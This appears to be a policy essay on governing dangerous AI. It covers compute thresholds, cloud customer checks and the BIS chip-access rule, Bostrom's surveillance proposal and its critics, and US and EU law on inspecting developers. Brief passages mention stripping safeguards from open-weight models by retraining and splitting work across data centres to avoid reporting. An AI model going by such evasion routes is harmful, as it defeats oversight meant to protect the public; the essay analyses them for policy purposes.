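| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.5 years | 1.7 × 10^24 | 9 weeks |
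| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 14 months | 2.8 × 10^22 | 26 hours |

The 26-hour figure is only a rough guide, since a rate seen over a short period may not last. But even at the slow rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take a tenth of that in about two years. At the fast rate, that drop will take less than seven months. Anyone who trained the model then would fall below the draft's threshold and owe nothing. Congress could lower the threshold to keep up, but each cut would cover more universities and small firms, most of them doing harmless work.

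A fixed compute threshold still works fairly well as an early warning, because the most capable new models have generally used more compute than earlier ones, but it works badly for containing a capability that somebody has already demonstrated.

Open models weaken it further. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone can download a copy, remove its safeguards with a little retraining and run it without asking permission. By 2026 the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. A threshold for training compute might require the original developer to test the model before release, if that developer is in a country with such a law, but it does not restrict the people who download the model.

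Running a model also takes far less hardware than training one. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up about 500 gigabytes and fits on a single server with eight H100 chips. Renting such a server costs roughly $20 an hour.

So watching the frontier developers controls access to a new capability for perhaps four months on average, though open models may lag further behind in real work than on tests. Four months is long enough to be useful. If testers find that a new model is good at breaking into a common kind of software, the software's makers have some time to fix it before everyone has a model that can do the same.

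### Checking who rents the chips

Most people who want hundreds of chips rent them, so cloud companies are the next place to look. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers identify their customers. According to the law firm Akin (2024), each provider would set up a programme to verify identities and find out who really owned every account, American or foreign. It would make its foreign resellers do the same, and would report to the department on its foreign customers.

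Providers would also have to report any deal with a foreigner that could lead to the training of a large AI model useful for cyberattacks. The department could then restrict or forbid accounts if it had reasonable grounds to think that a foreign person or country was using American cloud services for cyberattacks.

The proposal would have reached well beyond AI. In *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, Slack, Duffy and colleagues compared it to the rules for banks and noted that it covered proxy services and the services that translate website names into addresses. Neither kind of service is used to train frontier models. The customer checks came from a 2021 executive order against cybercrime, and the AI reports were added later.

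The proposal appears never to have become a final rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as not enacted. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden order behind the AI reports. The identity checks are based on the 2021 order, which Trump signed, so that part of the proposal would be easier to revive.

The US government has since taken a narrower approach, using export controls. A rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop people from getting around its limits on chip exports by renting the chips in third countries.

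Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the US Bureau of Industry and Security's measure of a chip's power. That is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch.

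Renting that many chips for a year at $2.50 per chip per hour would cost about $16 million, so no ordinary person will reach the limit. But a data centre can't tell which customers are Chinese-owned unless it asks all its sizeable customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that BIS expects exporters to keep records of these checks, including who directly or indirectly owns the customers. If a data centre can't or won't answer, the exporter must resolve the doubt before shipping. A BIS rule of January 2026, published in the Federal Register, already imposed a similar condition on some chip sales to China itself, requiring the buyer to screen for unauthorised remote users.

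A court may strike down the new rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to tell companies that selling computing capacity was not an export. BIS had also backed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it this authority, but Congress has not passed it.

The rule is also a poor test of danger, because it depends on where a customer has its headquarters, not on what it does. A terrorist front company based in Ohio or Belgium could rent 750 chips without triggering it. A Chinese company could try to avoid the rule by splitting its work among unconnected data centres, since the rule adds up capacity only within one data centre or across linked ones. That would make training a large model slower and more awkward, though perhaps not impossible.

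The rule doesn't cover the $20-an-hour server that can run an open model. Covering it would require identity checks on almost every cloud customer, as the 2024 proposal would have done. Those checks would give the provider only a name, so it would have to inspect the customer's work to learn whether they were designing a pathogen or doing chemistry homework. Smaller open models run on home computers, where no provider is involved, and monitoring them would require putting software or special chips into people's own machines.

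### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the extreme case, in which one person can destroy a city or more. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, and he thinks they have avoided a black one so far only by luck.

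His main example is "easy nukes". Building an atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, but nobody knew that until physicists worked it out. If a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, some people would have blown up cities out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what happened. Governments couldn't have confiscated all the world's glass to stop them.

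The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people have widely varying motives, including a few who would destroy civilization even if it badly harmed them too. By devastation he means at least the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than half for over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

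He considers the milder remedies and finds that none works in general. Secrecy fails because other scientists rediscover the idea. Restricting materials fails if they are already widely available, and the threat of prison doesn't deter people who don't care what happens to them. Even halving the number of would-be attackers might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because it helps only if the number needed to cause a disaster lies between the old total and the new one. That number could be thousands if a new weapon lets each attacker kill a million people, or just one if it lets a single person kill everybody.

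The remaining option is policing that catches people before they act. In Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones facing all directions. The tag sends encrypted video and sound to computers, where AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station watches the feed. The officer can ask the wearer to explain, or can send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places that already have enough sensors. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both software and people monitor the officers.

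Bostrom argues that a state might have to build such a system before it needed it, because a laboratory could publish a result one week and a blogger could explain how to turn it into a weapon the next. The state could keep the system mostly switched off, but he admits that this amounts to "turnkey totalitarianism" and is risky even if nobody intends to switch it fully on.

Bostrom claims only that the hypothesis gives one more reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, and that the reason is as strong as the hypothesis is probable. He says almost nothing about the panopticon's disadvantages, warns readers not to conclude that they are weak, and offers no verdict on the overall balance. People often call him an advocate of the panopticon, which goes too far, but he makes that mistake easy. The summary at the front of the paper says that a general capacity to deal with such inventions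 would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", and readers who stop there won't see the qualifications.

His argument also applies to only some of the risks from AI. He distinguishes weapons that anyone can use from situations in which a few powerful actors have strong reasons to act recklessly, and he gives a race to build superintelligent machines as a possible example of the second. Tagging the whole population wouldn't slow that race, and he thinks stronger control at home could even make conflict between states worse. If the main danger is that OpenAI or a Chinese rival loses control of a model, his reasoning supports inspecting developers and getting states to agree on limits. It supports watching individuals only if AI lets individuals kill on a huge scale.

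### Could the world afford it?

Bostrom says that if the cost fell to around $140 a person per year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1 percent of world GDP. The $140 is an assumption, not an estimate of what the tags and officers would cost. For 8 billion people:

8 billion × $140 = $1.12 trillion a year

World GDP is now roughly $120 trillion at market exchange rates, so the share is about 0.9 percent. Measured by purchasing power, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, world GDP is more than $200 trillion and the share is about half a percent. When Bostrom published the paper in 2019, there were about 7.7 billion people and world GDP was about $88 trillion at market rates. The share was then 1.2 percent at market rates and about 0.8 percent by purchasing power, so his statement was true only on the second measure. Market rates are the better measure for the equipment,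 because cameras and chips cost much the same everywhere, but purchasing power is better for the officers' wages.

In a country where income is $700 a person, the average cost of $140 would be a fifth of that, so rich countries would have to pay for poor ones or leave gaps in a system that is supposed to have none.

Bostrom thinks the panopticon might even save money by nearly eliminating many crimes, and with them much of the cost of police, courts and prisons. That is possible if it works as intended. But his estimate leaves out what people would lose by living under it, although he says elsewhere in the paper that they might become more guarded and conventional. If the average person would pay $140 a year to be rid of the tag, the real cost is twice his estimate.

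### Eight million false alarms

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use a weapon of mass destruction and that no threat would deter them. One in a million of 8 billion people is 8,000. Suppose the monitoring system recognises every one of them and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of everybody else:

8 billion × 0.1% = 8 million

The system would flag a thousand harmless people for each dangerous one. Although it would be right about 99.9 percent of the population, a person it flagged would have only a 0.1 percent chance of being dangerous. This problem arises in any search for something very rare, and it gets worse if dangerous people are rarer than Bostrom supposes. If there were 80 of them, the system would raise 100,000 false alarms for each real one.

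If the 0.1 percent false-alarm rate applied every day and false alarms were random, about 31 percent of harmless people, or around 2.5 billion, would trigger at least one alarm in a year.

Checking the alarms wouldn't be very hard. If an officer took 15 minutes over each, 8 million alarms a day would need about 250,000 officers working eight-hour shifts, who would cost little compared with $1.12 trillion. If the officers cleared 99.9 percent of the harmless people, only 8,000 harmless people would remain, one for each real plotter. But the officers can clear that many only if they make different mistakes from the software. A farmer with a shed full of fertilizer, or a graduate student who handles viruses, may look suspicious to both.

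Missed attackers are just as much of a problem. A system that missed 1 percent of the 8,000 would leave 80 people free, and in Bostrom's example each could destroy a city. Officials could make the system more sensitive, but then it would flag more harmless people.

What happens to the people flagged matters more than how many there are, because a short call through the tag does far less harm than prison. Bostrom suggests that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. That would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners, so the system could wrongly jail at most one person in 10,000. The 0.1 percent rate is ten times that limit.

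Narrower monitoring wrongly flags fewer people. Among 100,000 large cloud customers, the same error rate would produce 100 false alarms, which a small staff could investigate properly. But the share of alarms that are false would be no lower unless dangerous people were more common among those customers than in the population. Monitoring therefore works best where there is already reason for suspicion, such as when a customer rents a large number of chips through a company with hidden owners.

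### Would the watchers be the greater danger?

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and technological progress, argues that a global surveillance state would fail even if preventing catastrophes were all that mattered. Bostrom imagines a state with the power to stop a dangerous technology, but Tabarrok replies that the state might not use its power for that. To stay in control, it would crush dissent, and it would have good reason to hold back any new industry that might create rivals. States have killed enormous numbers of their own people. A world state would also have reasons to develop dangerous weapons, and an AI that watched everyone and could send armed police would itself be a serious AI risk.

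He also thinks other inventions can make dangerous ones safe. Cheap vaccines and better masks would protect people from an engineered virus without anyone watching them. Since nobody can predict which discoveries will be protective, he would rather speed up technology in general than let governments choose what to slow down. Bans can also backfire, since power companies would obey a ban on a cheaper way to enrich uranium but North Korea would not.

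The point about power seems right, and Bostrom partly concedes it when he says that a world government captured by the wrong ideology might never allow an alternative. The point about vaccines is weaker. After a vaccine is discovered, somebody still has to manufacture it and get it to billions of people, while an attacker may need to succeed only once. Bostrom is also writing about inventions that devastate the world by default, so he already assumes that no such defence is ready in time. Tabarrok can reasonably doubt that inventions like that exist, but then he is disputing Bostrom's hypothesis rather than his remedy.

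In a 2008 post on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan gave a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years. He warned that exaggerated fear of catastrophe could become the excuse for creating such a government.

Caplan's reasoning, which he explained on Econlib (2005), is that totalitarian states tend to soften when a new leader takes over. While free countries exist, a totalitarian state has to let its future leaders learn about the outside world or fall behind, and what they learn can destroy their faith in the system. Under a world government, there would be no free countries to learn about or fall behind. He concluded that the great dangers were movement towards world government and any technology that made succession easier to manage. A panopticon without gaps would need something close to a world government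 to run it. It might also make succession safer for the regime, which could watch its future leaders all day and pick the loyal ones.

Caplan's 5 percent is, by his own account, a guess. Spread evenly, it comes to about 1 in 20,000 a year, while Jones's figure of 1 percent over two decades for extinction from AI comes to 1 in 2,000. But Caplan's figure doesn't assume that anyone builds a panopticon, and the important question is how much building one would raise the chance of tyranny. Suppose it removed a 1 percent risk of extinction. If permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction, the panopticon would do more harm than good if it raised the chance of tyranny by more than one percentage point. Nobody has a good way to estimate the increase, but more than one point seems plausible.

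The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* adds that people who suffer under a world government can't move elsewhere. This is a strong objection to a worldwide system but a much weaker one to a national law on cloud computing. Developers and customers can escape a national law by going abroad, though that also makes the law less effective.

Adam Thierer's objection is more practical. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), a report for the R Street Institute, he called a global AI regulator unwise and unlikely to work, because countries won't give up a powerful technology while their rivals develop it. He would rely on constant communication between governments and developers, voluntary standards, and agreements about particular malicious uses, while the United States maintained its own capabilities.

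Thierer is probably right that the major powers won't accept a world regulator soon. But the talks and voluntary standards he proposes do little about someone who ignores them, and his doubts about cooperation apply to them too. The BIS rule falls between voluntary standards and a world government. It lets the United States make demands of foreign data centres that need American chips, without a global body. This influence will last only while those chips are hard to replace, and a libertarian may object to it as much as to a world regulator.

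### Guarding the bottleneck

Bostrom suggests starting with partial measures. In biology, governments could track dangerous materials, check the backgrounds of people in certain laboratories and protect whistleblowers. They could also have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. He warns that such measures cover only some dangers and may work only for a time.

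They suit AI quite well, because someone who asks a model for help with a weapon usually still has to obtain something physical. A person who designs a virus with an open model at home leaves no record with an AI company, but probably has to order DNA from a supplier. Checking the orders at a few dozen suppliers affects far fewer people than reading everyone's conversations with chatbots, and it also catches people who never used AI. It wouldn't help against a cyberattack, which needs only computers. The more promising approach to cyberattacks is to give defenders the new models first and use the four months to repair the software.

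## What may a government inspect without violating rights?

To guard a bottleneck, a government has to inspect private businesses, whether they make DNA, rent out chips or train models. In the United States, the main limit on this is the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches by the government and protects companies as well as people. An "administrative search" is an official inspection to check compliance with regulation rather than to gather evidence of a crime. The rules are looser than for a police raid, but an inspector usually can't just walk in.

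### When an inspector needs a warrant

The basic rule is that an inspector needs consent or a warrant to enter a building, whether it is a home or a warehouse. The Supreme Court set this rule in two 1967 cases. In *Camara v. Municipal Court*, a San Francisco tenant had refused to let a housing inspector into his flat. In *See v. Seattle*, a businessman had refused to let a fire inspector into his locked warehouse. The cities prosecuted both men, and the Court ruled in the men's favor.

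In September 1975 a federal safety inspector arrived at Bill Barlow's plumbing and electrical business in Pocatello, Idaho. Nobody had complained about the firm, which had come up in the agency's selection process. Barlow turned him away because the inspector had no warrant. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–3 for Barlow. The majority reasoned that the Fourth Amendment should cover businesses, since it arose partly in response to British officials' sweeping powers of search, which had hurt merchants most.

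But this kind of warrant is easy to get. Police who want to search a house must show probable cause to expect evidence of a crime there. A safety inspector only has to show that the business was chosen under a reasonable general plan, such as one that sets how often each type of industry is inspected. A judge can also issue the warrant *ex parte*, without telling the business, so the inspector can still arrive by surprise. The warrant's main purpose is to have someone other than the inspector check why the agency chose this business, and to tell the owner the limits of the search.

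### The exception for closely regulated industries

Some businesses get less protection from warrantless searches. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police officers inspected a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant, under a state law on businesses that take cars apart. The owner had neither the licence nor the record book that the law required, and the officers found stolen vehicles on the lot. The Supreme Court upheld the search because the industry was "closely regulated". A warrantless search in such an industry is reasonable if it meets three conditions: the government has a substantial interest in regulating the business, the regulation can't work without such searches, and the law makes inspections regular and limited enough to substitute for a warrant.

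The U.S. Supreme Court narrowed the exception in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to record their guests' details, keep them for 90 days and show them to any police officer on demand. An owner who refused faced up to six months in jail. The Court struck down the duty to show the records, by five votes to four, because police could arrest an owner who refused before anyone neutral had reviewed the demand. The city could still require hotels to keep the records. It could also demand them with an administrative subpoena, a simple form that the officer fills in, as long as the owner could ask a judge or similar official to cancel it before facing a penalty.

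The Court added that in 45 years it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. Little concluded in *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required* that the Court appeared to be restricting the exception for such industries.

Lower courts have kept extending the government's power to search closely regulated industries anyway. Maine requires lobster boats to carry devices that report their location whenever they are in the water. A federal appeals court upheld this in November 2025 as an administrative search of a closely regulated industry, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Thompson v. Wilson* (2025). On 5 October 2026 the Supreme Court refused to hear the fishermen's appeal. About 1,200 people can now be tracked, according to the foundation that represented the fishermen, quoted in AP's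 *Supreme Court declines to hear the case of a lobster fisherman*.

The justices' refusal to hear a case doesn't mean they agree with the result. The Cato Institute's *Thompson v. Wilson*, a brief supporting the fishermen, warns that any agency could copy Maine's approach, and that courts already treat a vast number of industries as closely regulated. The warning has some merit. The justices refused to treat hotels as closely regulated partly because running a hotel poses no clear and significant risk to the public, and the same seems true of catching lobsters.

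### An unannounced visit to an AI developer

If Congress let CAISI's inspectors enter OpenAI's offices unannounced, demand its training records and fine the company on the spot if it refused, courts would probably strike down the law, because AI doesn't yet look like a closely regulated industry.

In a case about Kansas animal breeders and kennels, a court considered factors including the history of warrantless inspections, how extensive the regulation was and whether other places regulated the industry in the same way, according to the Animal Legal & Historical Center. AI developers have no history of such inspections. California's law took effect only in 2026, New York's and Illinois's start in 2027, and the law firm Akerman says the industry has run largely on voluntary commitments.

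The government's best argument is that a model capable of helping someone kill thousands of people poses a much clearer risk than a hotel does. The industry's youth also matters less than it seems. Stone quarries had no long tradition of regulation, but in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981) the U.S. Supreme Court allowed inspections of them without warrants because what matters is how pervasive and regular the regulation is. If Congress licensed frontier developers and inspected them every quarter, a court might well add AI to the list within a few years. The doctrine is odd in this respect, because a business loses protection against searches as the government regulates it more heavily.

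Even then, the inspection would have to meet the three conditions from *Burger*. Preventing mass deaths is obviously a substantial interest, but necessity is harder to show. A developer could delete a log in seconds, but Los Angeles made the same argument about hotel registers, and the U.S. Supreme Court answered that police could get an *ex parte* warrant or guard the register until a hearing. A server is harder to guard than a register, so an AI inspector should get the warrant before arriving. This wouldn't be much work, since the United States has perhaps a dozen frontier developers, while Los Angeles alone has about 2,000 hotels.

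The third condition is the easiest to write into a law. Los Angeles let officers search any hotel as often as they liked, whereas the mining law in *Dewey* required at least four inspections a year of some mines. Congress could set a compute threshold and a required number of visits. So few companies would be above the threshold that inspectors could visit them all, and no official could single out a company that had displeased the administration.

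The government would probably lose the power to search without any review, but that would be a small loss because it could still get records with a subpoena and make surprise visits with an administrative warrant. Courts would very likely uphold a law that provided for both.

The government doesn't need a warrant when a company consents to an inspection, and American testing of AI models has so far relied on consent. Under the executive order that preceded the Fable episode, developers may give the government access to models before release. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) calls this review "not-so 'voluntary'" because the government could impose export controls on a company that refused. In *Bumper v. North Carolina* (1968), the Supreme Court held that agreeing to a search isn't consent if the officer has claimed the power to search anyway. It is unclear whether a court would treat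 a threat of export controls the same way.

An inspector also needs a statute authorizing the inspection. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that Congress must act because courts now examine agencies' claims of authority more strictly than they have for decades. It also recommends that Congress free AI regulators from slow administrative procedures. That seems riskier, because those procedures make an agency publish its rules and hear objections first. Anthropic had neither protection when the White House restricted its models.

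### Records held by somebody else

A government can often learn about people without searching them, by asking a company that holds their records. American law on this grew out of banking. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 led to rules that banks keep records of their customers' transactions and report cash transactions above $10,000. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld both duties, holding that making a bank keep records isn't a search and that reports on large cash transactions were reasonable. Justice Lewis Powell voted with the majority but warned that significantly extending the reporting would raise difficult constitutional questions.

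Two years later, in *United States v. Miller*, the Court held that a customer has no reasonable expectation of privacy in cheques and deposit slips, because he has voluntarily shown them to the bank. This is the third-party doctrine. Congress thought the ruling went too far, and in 1978 gave bank customers a right to notice and a chance to object in many cases.

Applied strictly, the doctrine would let officials read nearly everything people store with a cloud company. The Supreme Court has since limited it. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court held that police had conducted a search when they got seven days of a suspect's location records from a phone company. It went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026). Police investigating a Virginia bank robbery had made Google hand over data on every phone within 150 metres of the bank around the time of the crime. The Court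 held that this was a search even though it covered only a couple of hours. The majority compared the location records to emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably regard as their own even when they are on Google's servers. The Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) applied these doctrines to AI shortly before *Chatrie*. Lu thinks the government can probably get a cloud customer's usage and payment records without a warrant, because the provider already uses them to run its business, but that customers who encrypt their data have a good claim to privacy in its contents. *Chatrie* strengthens her argument, though it concerned private information on people's phones, and a court might give less protection to a company's training data.

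| What officials want | What they would probably need |
|---|---|
| A cloud customer's name, payments and hours of chip use | A statute or subpoena, but no warrant |
| A developer's own training logs and safety tests | A subpoena or administrative warrant, with review before any penalty |
| A cloud customer's encrypted code and data | A warrant |
| Chatbot users' conversations | A warrant, if courts treat them like emails |

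A developer can consent to a search of its own files, but it may not be able to waive its users' rights. If an inspector looking for signs of a dangerous model opens a folder of user conversations, those users may have a claim even though the company cooperated.

A government might try to avoid the Fourth Amendment's limits by making the cloud company do the search. The amendment binds only the government, so a company may search its own servers and report what it finds. Lu draws on cases about images of child sexual abuse. American companies must report these images if they find them, but don't have to look for them. Appeals courts have held that a company that chooses to look is acting on its own behalf. If a law ordered cloud providers to scan their customers' training runs, the providers would probably count as government agents, and the Fourth Amendment would apply to them. An auditor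 whom the law required a developer to hire might also count as a government agent, at least if the auditor reported to the state.

Two appeals courts held that investigators went beyond a company's search when they opened a file that its software had flagged but no employee had opened, but two others disagreed. In some parts of the country, officials could therefore need a warrant to examine a training run that a cloud company's software flagged as suspicious.

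### What bank reporting costs and yields

Banking is the best available guide to what happens when private companies report on their customers at scale. In a 2018 report, *Getting to Effectiveness*, the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 institutions about their work in 2017. They had spent about $2.4 billion on preventing money laundering and employed 14,000 people for it. Their systems raised about 16 million alerts, which led to some 640,000 reports of suspicious activity. At the typical bank, investigators followed up on about 4 percent of the reports. As a rough calculation:

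640,000 × 4% = 25,600 follow-ups

$2.4 billion ÷ 25,600 ≈ $94,000 per follow-up

That figure is probably too high, because the money also paid for customer checks and more than 5 million reports of large cash transactions. The banks also have an interest in making the system look wasteful, and they can't see when investigators search the reports in the government's database. A 2020 study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found greater use of the reports. About 72 percent of the staff it surveyed at six federal law enforcement agencies had used bank reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. Compliance took about 2 percent of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks it studied and less than 1 percent at each of the three largest. Neither study shows how much crime the reports prevented.

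The system also now covers far more people than when the Court approved it. In 2023 the threshold for cash reports was still $10,000, worth only about $1,400 in 1972 prices, and banks filed more than 20 million of these reports that year. Inflation caused the expansion that Powell warned about, without legislators having to vote for it. A cloud rule could expand in the same way if its threshold were based on dollars spent or chips rented, since both are likely to rise with ordinary use of AI.

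A rule requiring cloud companies to report customers who rent hundreds of chips would still produce thousands of reports at first, not millions. But the companies would have the same incentive to report too much as banks, which risk a fine for missing a criminal but not for filing a useless report.

### Forced speech and trade secrets

The First Amendment limits what the government can make companies say. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), it can require a business to disclose uncontroversial facts if doing so isn't unduly burdensome. Lu thinks a requirement to report how many chips a customer used, and for how many days, would pass easily. Requiring the company to judge whether the customer's model could help criminals is more doubtful, because the answer is partly an opinion. She also argues that forcing a company to write software that breaks its own encryption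 would be compelled speech. That argument treats code as speech, and the Supreme Court hasn't settled how far code counts as speech. When inspecting developers, the government would be safest demanding existing test results and having its own experts draw the conclusions.

Trade secrets rarely prevent an inspection, but they limit what the government may do with the results. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. The government may have to pay for them if it promises confidentiality and then reveals them. A company that hands over data knowing that the law allows publication has a much weaker claim. Federal officials who leak trade secrets without legal authority also commit a crime. These rules work reasonably well for a recipe or a customer list, but badly for the weights of a dangerous model, because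 compensating the company after the weights become public doesn't make anyone safer.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that an AI system could screen a developer's code and tell inspectors only whether it had found forbidden research, which would help protect the developer's secrets. American courts might not call this a search, since they have held that having a dog sniff luggage for drugs isn't a search because it reveals only contraband. But a program that reads every file takes in much more information than a dog does, even if it reports only one fact, and *Chatrie* repeats an older rule that a search counts as a search however little it reveals.

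### The European test

European courts ask whether an interference with a right was proportionate, meaning suitable for its aim, necessary and not excessive, and they don't always require a judge to approve it in advance. The proportionality test makes judges weigh a right against a benefit, which some philosophers think nobody can properly do.

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, the home and correspondence. In *Niemietz v. Germany* (1992), the European Court of Human Rights applied it to a lawyer's office, but said that states may go further with business premises than with homes. In *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002), it ruled against France because inspectors had entered road-building companies' premises and taken documents without a court's permission. In *Delta Pekárny v. Czech Republic* (2014), it said that an inspection without a warrant can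 be lawful if a court can afterwards examine whether it was necessary, how long it lasted and what it covered. The company won because the Czech courts had not done this properly.

Court review after an inspection is less useful to an AI developer than to a bakery like Delta Pekárny, because officials who have learned how a model works will still know it even if a court bars them from using what they found.

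The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission two main powers over the makers of general-purpose models, enforceable since 2 August 2026. Article 91 lets it demand the documents that the act requires developers to keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model itself if that information isn't enough, or if it needs to investigate a serious risk across the EU. The office can appoint independent experts and ask for access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

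The safeguards are fairly strong. Each demand must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline. The AI Office can hold a structured dialogue with the company first, and it must consult a board of member states before it evaluates a model. Officials must protect trade secrets and source code. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must let the company respond, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine. But the Commission investigates, decides and fines, so a company that objects may not reach a neutral judge until after the penalty, which the American rule in *Patel* would not allow.

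Neither article lets officials turn up unannounced. The Commission can do so in competition cases, but courts can limit how it uses that power. In *Deutsche Bahn v Commission* (2015), the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission could raid the German railway company without a judge's warrant. But it annulled two of the three raids because officials had been told about an unrelated suspicion before the first one and may have gone in looking for evidence of it.

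European judges have been stricter about monitoring the public. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice struck down an EU law that made telecom companies keep records of practically everyone's calls and messages, though not their content, for at least six months. A rule that made developers keep every chatbot conversation for inspectors would be more intrusive, so it would probably fail unless limited to particular suspects or threats.

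### How chemical weapons inspectors got in

The United States has already let foreign inspectors into private companies without giving up the warrant rule. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sends international inspectors to ordinary chemical plants because many nerve gas ingredients also have peaceful uses. American companies worried about industrial espionage, so Congress passed a law in 1998 that sets out how inspections proceed.

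The government first asks the owner for consent, which the owner may refuse for any reason or none. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government needs an administrative warrant much like the one in *Barlow's*. For a "challenge inspection", which follows another country's accusation of a treaty violation at the site, it needs a criminal warrant based on probable cause. This division is sensible because only a challenge inspection treats the company as a suspect.

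The law also limits who can attend an inspection and what inspectors can see. An FBI agent accompanies the inspectors, but employees of the federal environmental and workplace-safety agencies may not, so a company doesn't risk an unrelated fine by letting inspectors in. Unless the treaty requires it, inspectors can't look at financial, pricing, personnel or research data. During a challenge inspection, a company can cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers, as long as it makes a reasonable effort to show by other means that it isn't hiding a weapon. Samples may not leave the country for analysis. If the inspectors take a company's trade secrets, the company can sue the US government.

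These protections weakened the treaty somewhat. The president can refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, and critics feared that other countries would claim the same right. No country requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well the criminal-warrant procedure would work in an emergency.

Most of this could carry over to AI. Congress could ban immigration and tax officials from AI inspections, put users' conversations and staff records off limits, and require inspectors to examine a model's weights on the developer's own premises. The exclusion of research data, however, doesn't fit. A chemical inspector can test a sample from a tank without learning what the company plans to sell next year. The closest equivalent for AI is to test the finished model, but this doesn't reveal how the developer trained it or what else the developer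 is working on, which is often what an inspector most needs to know.

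## Can monitoring be designed to reveal less?

A rule about how developers train models often depends on a single fact, such as whether a training run stayed below 10^26 operations. An inspector could check this by reading the developer's code, data and logs. If the inspector could confirm that fact without seeing the rest, the developer would keep its secrets and officials would have less information to misuse.

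*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) calls this aim "structured transparency". A system has it to the extent that it enforces preset rules about who can learn what, when, and what they can do with it. A secret ballot is an old example, because everyone learns the result without learning how anyone else voted.

Suppose an agency wants to know how many cloud customers trained a model above a legal limit. Trask and colleagues would ask for up to five guarantees. Input privacy means that whoever does the counting can't read the customers' records. Output privacy means that nobody can work back from the total to a particular customer. Input verification shows that the records came from the cloud companies, and output verification shows that they were added up correctly. Flow governance keeps any one party from changing the arrangement,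 for instance by quietly asking for names as well.

Privacy and verification conflict because a number can't be verified on its own. A young man who shows his driving licence to get into a bar also reveals his address, but the bar wouldn't accept a birth date cut out of the card. Similarly, a developer that shares a log to prove when a training run stopped also reveals how it ran the training. A trusted go-between could read the log and report only when the run stopped, but then somebody has to watch the go-between. Trask and colleagues think cryptography can solve much of this problem, but they don't think it can stop people from copying information once they have it.

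Five methods could help with AI, and they differ most in what an inspector has to trust.

| Method | What the inspector sees | What stays hidden | What the inspector must trust | Maturity in 2026 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totals of compute use | Chip-hours per customer | Code, data and purpose | The cloud company's meters | Companies already keep them for billing | Very low |
| Commitments with spot checks | Whether sampled parts of a training record are true | Data and weights | Neutral machines, and that nobody can fake a record | Research and small prototypes | Perhaps a few percent of the training bill |
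| Sealed hardware | The answer from an agreed program | The data that went in | The chip maker and the seal | On sale, but breakable | Often a slowdown of less than 10 percent |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | That a stated claim is true | Everything else | Mathematics and software | Small models and light retraining | Huge for the developer, tiny for the inspector |
| Summaries of use | Common topics and their size | Individual conversations | The company that writes the summary | In use at Anthropic | A fraction of a cent per conversation |

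### Totals and commitments

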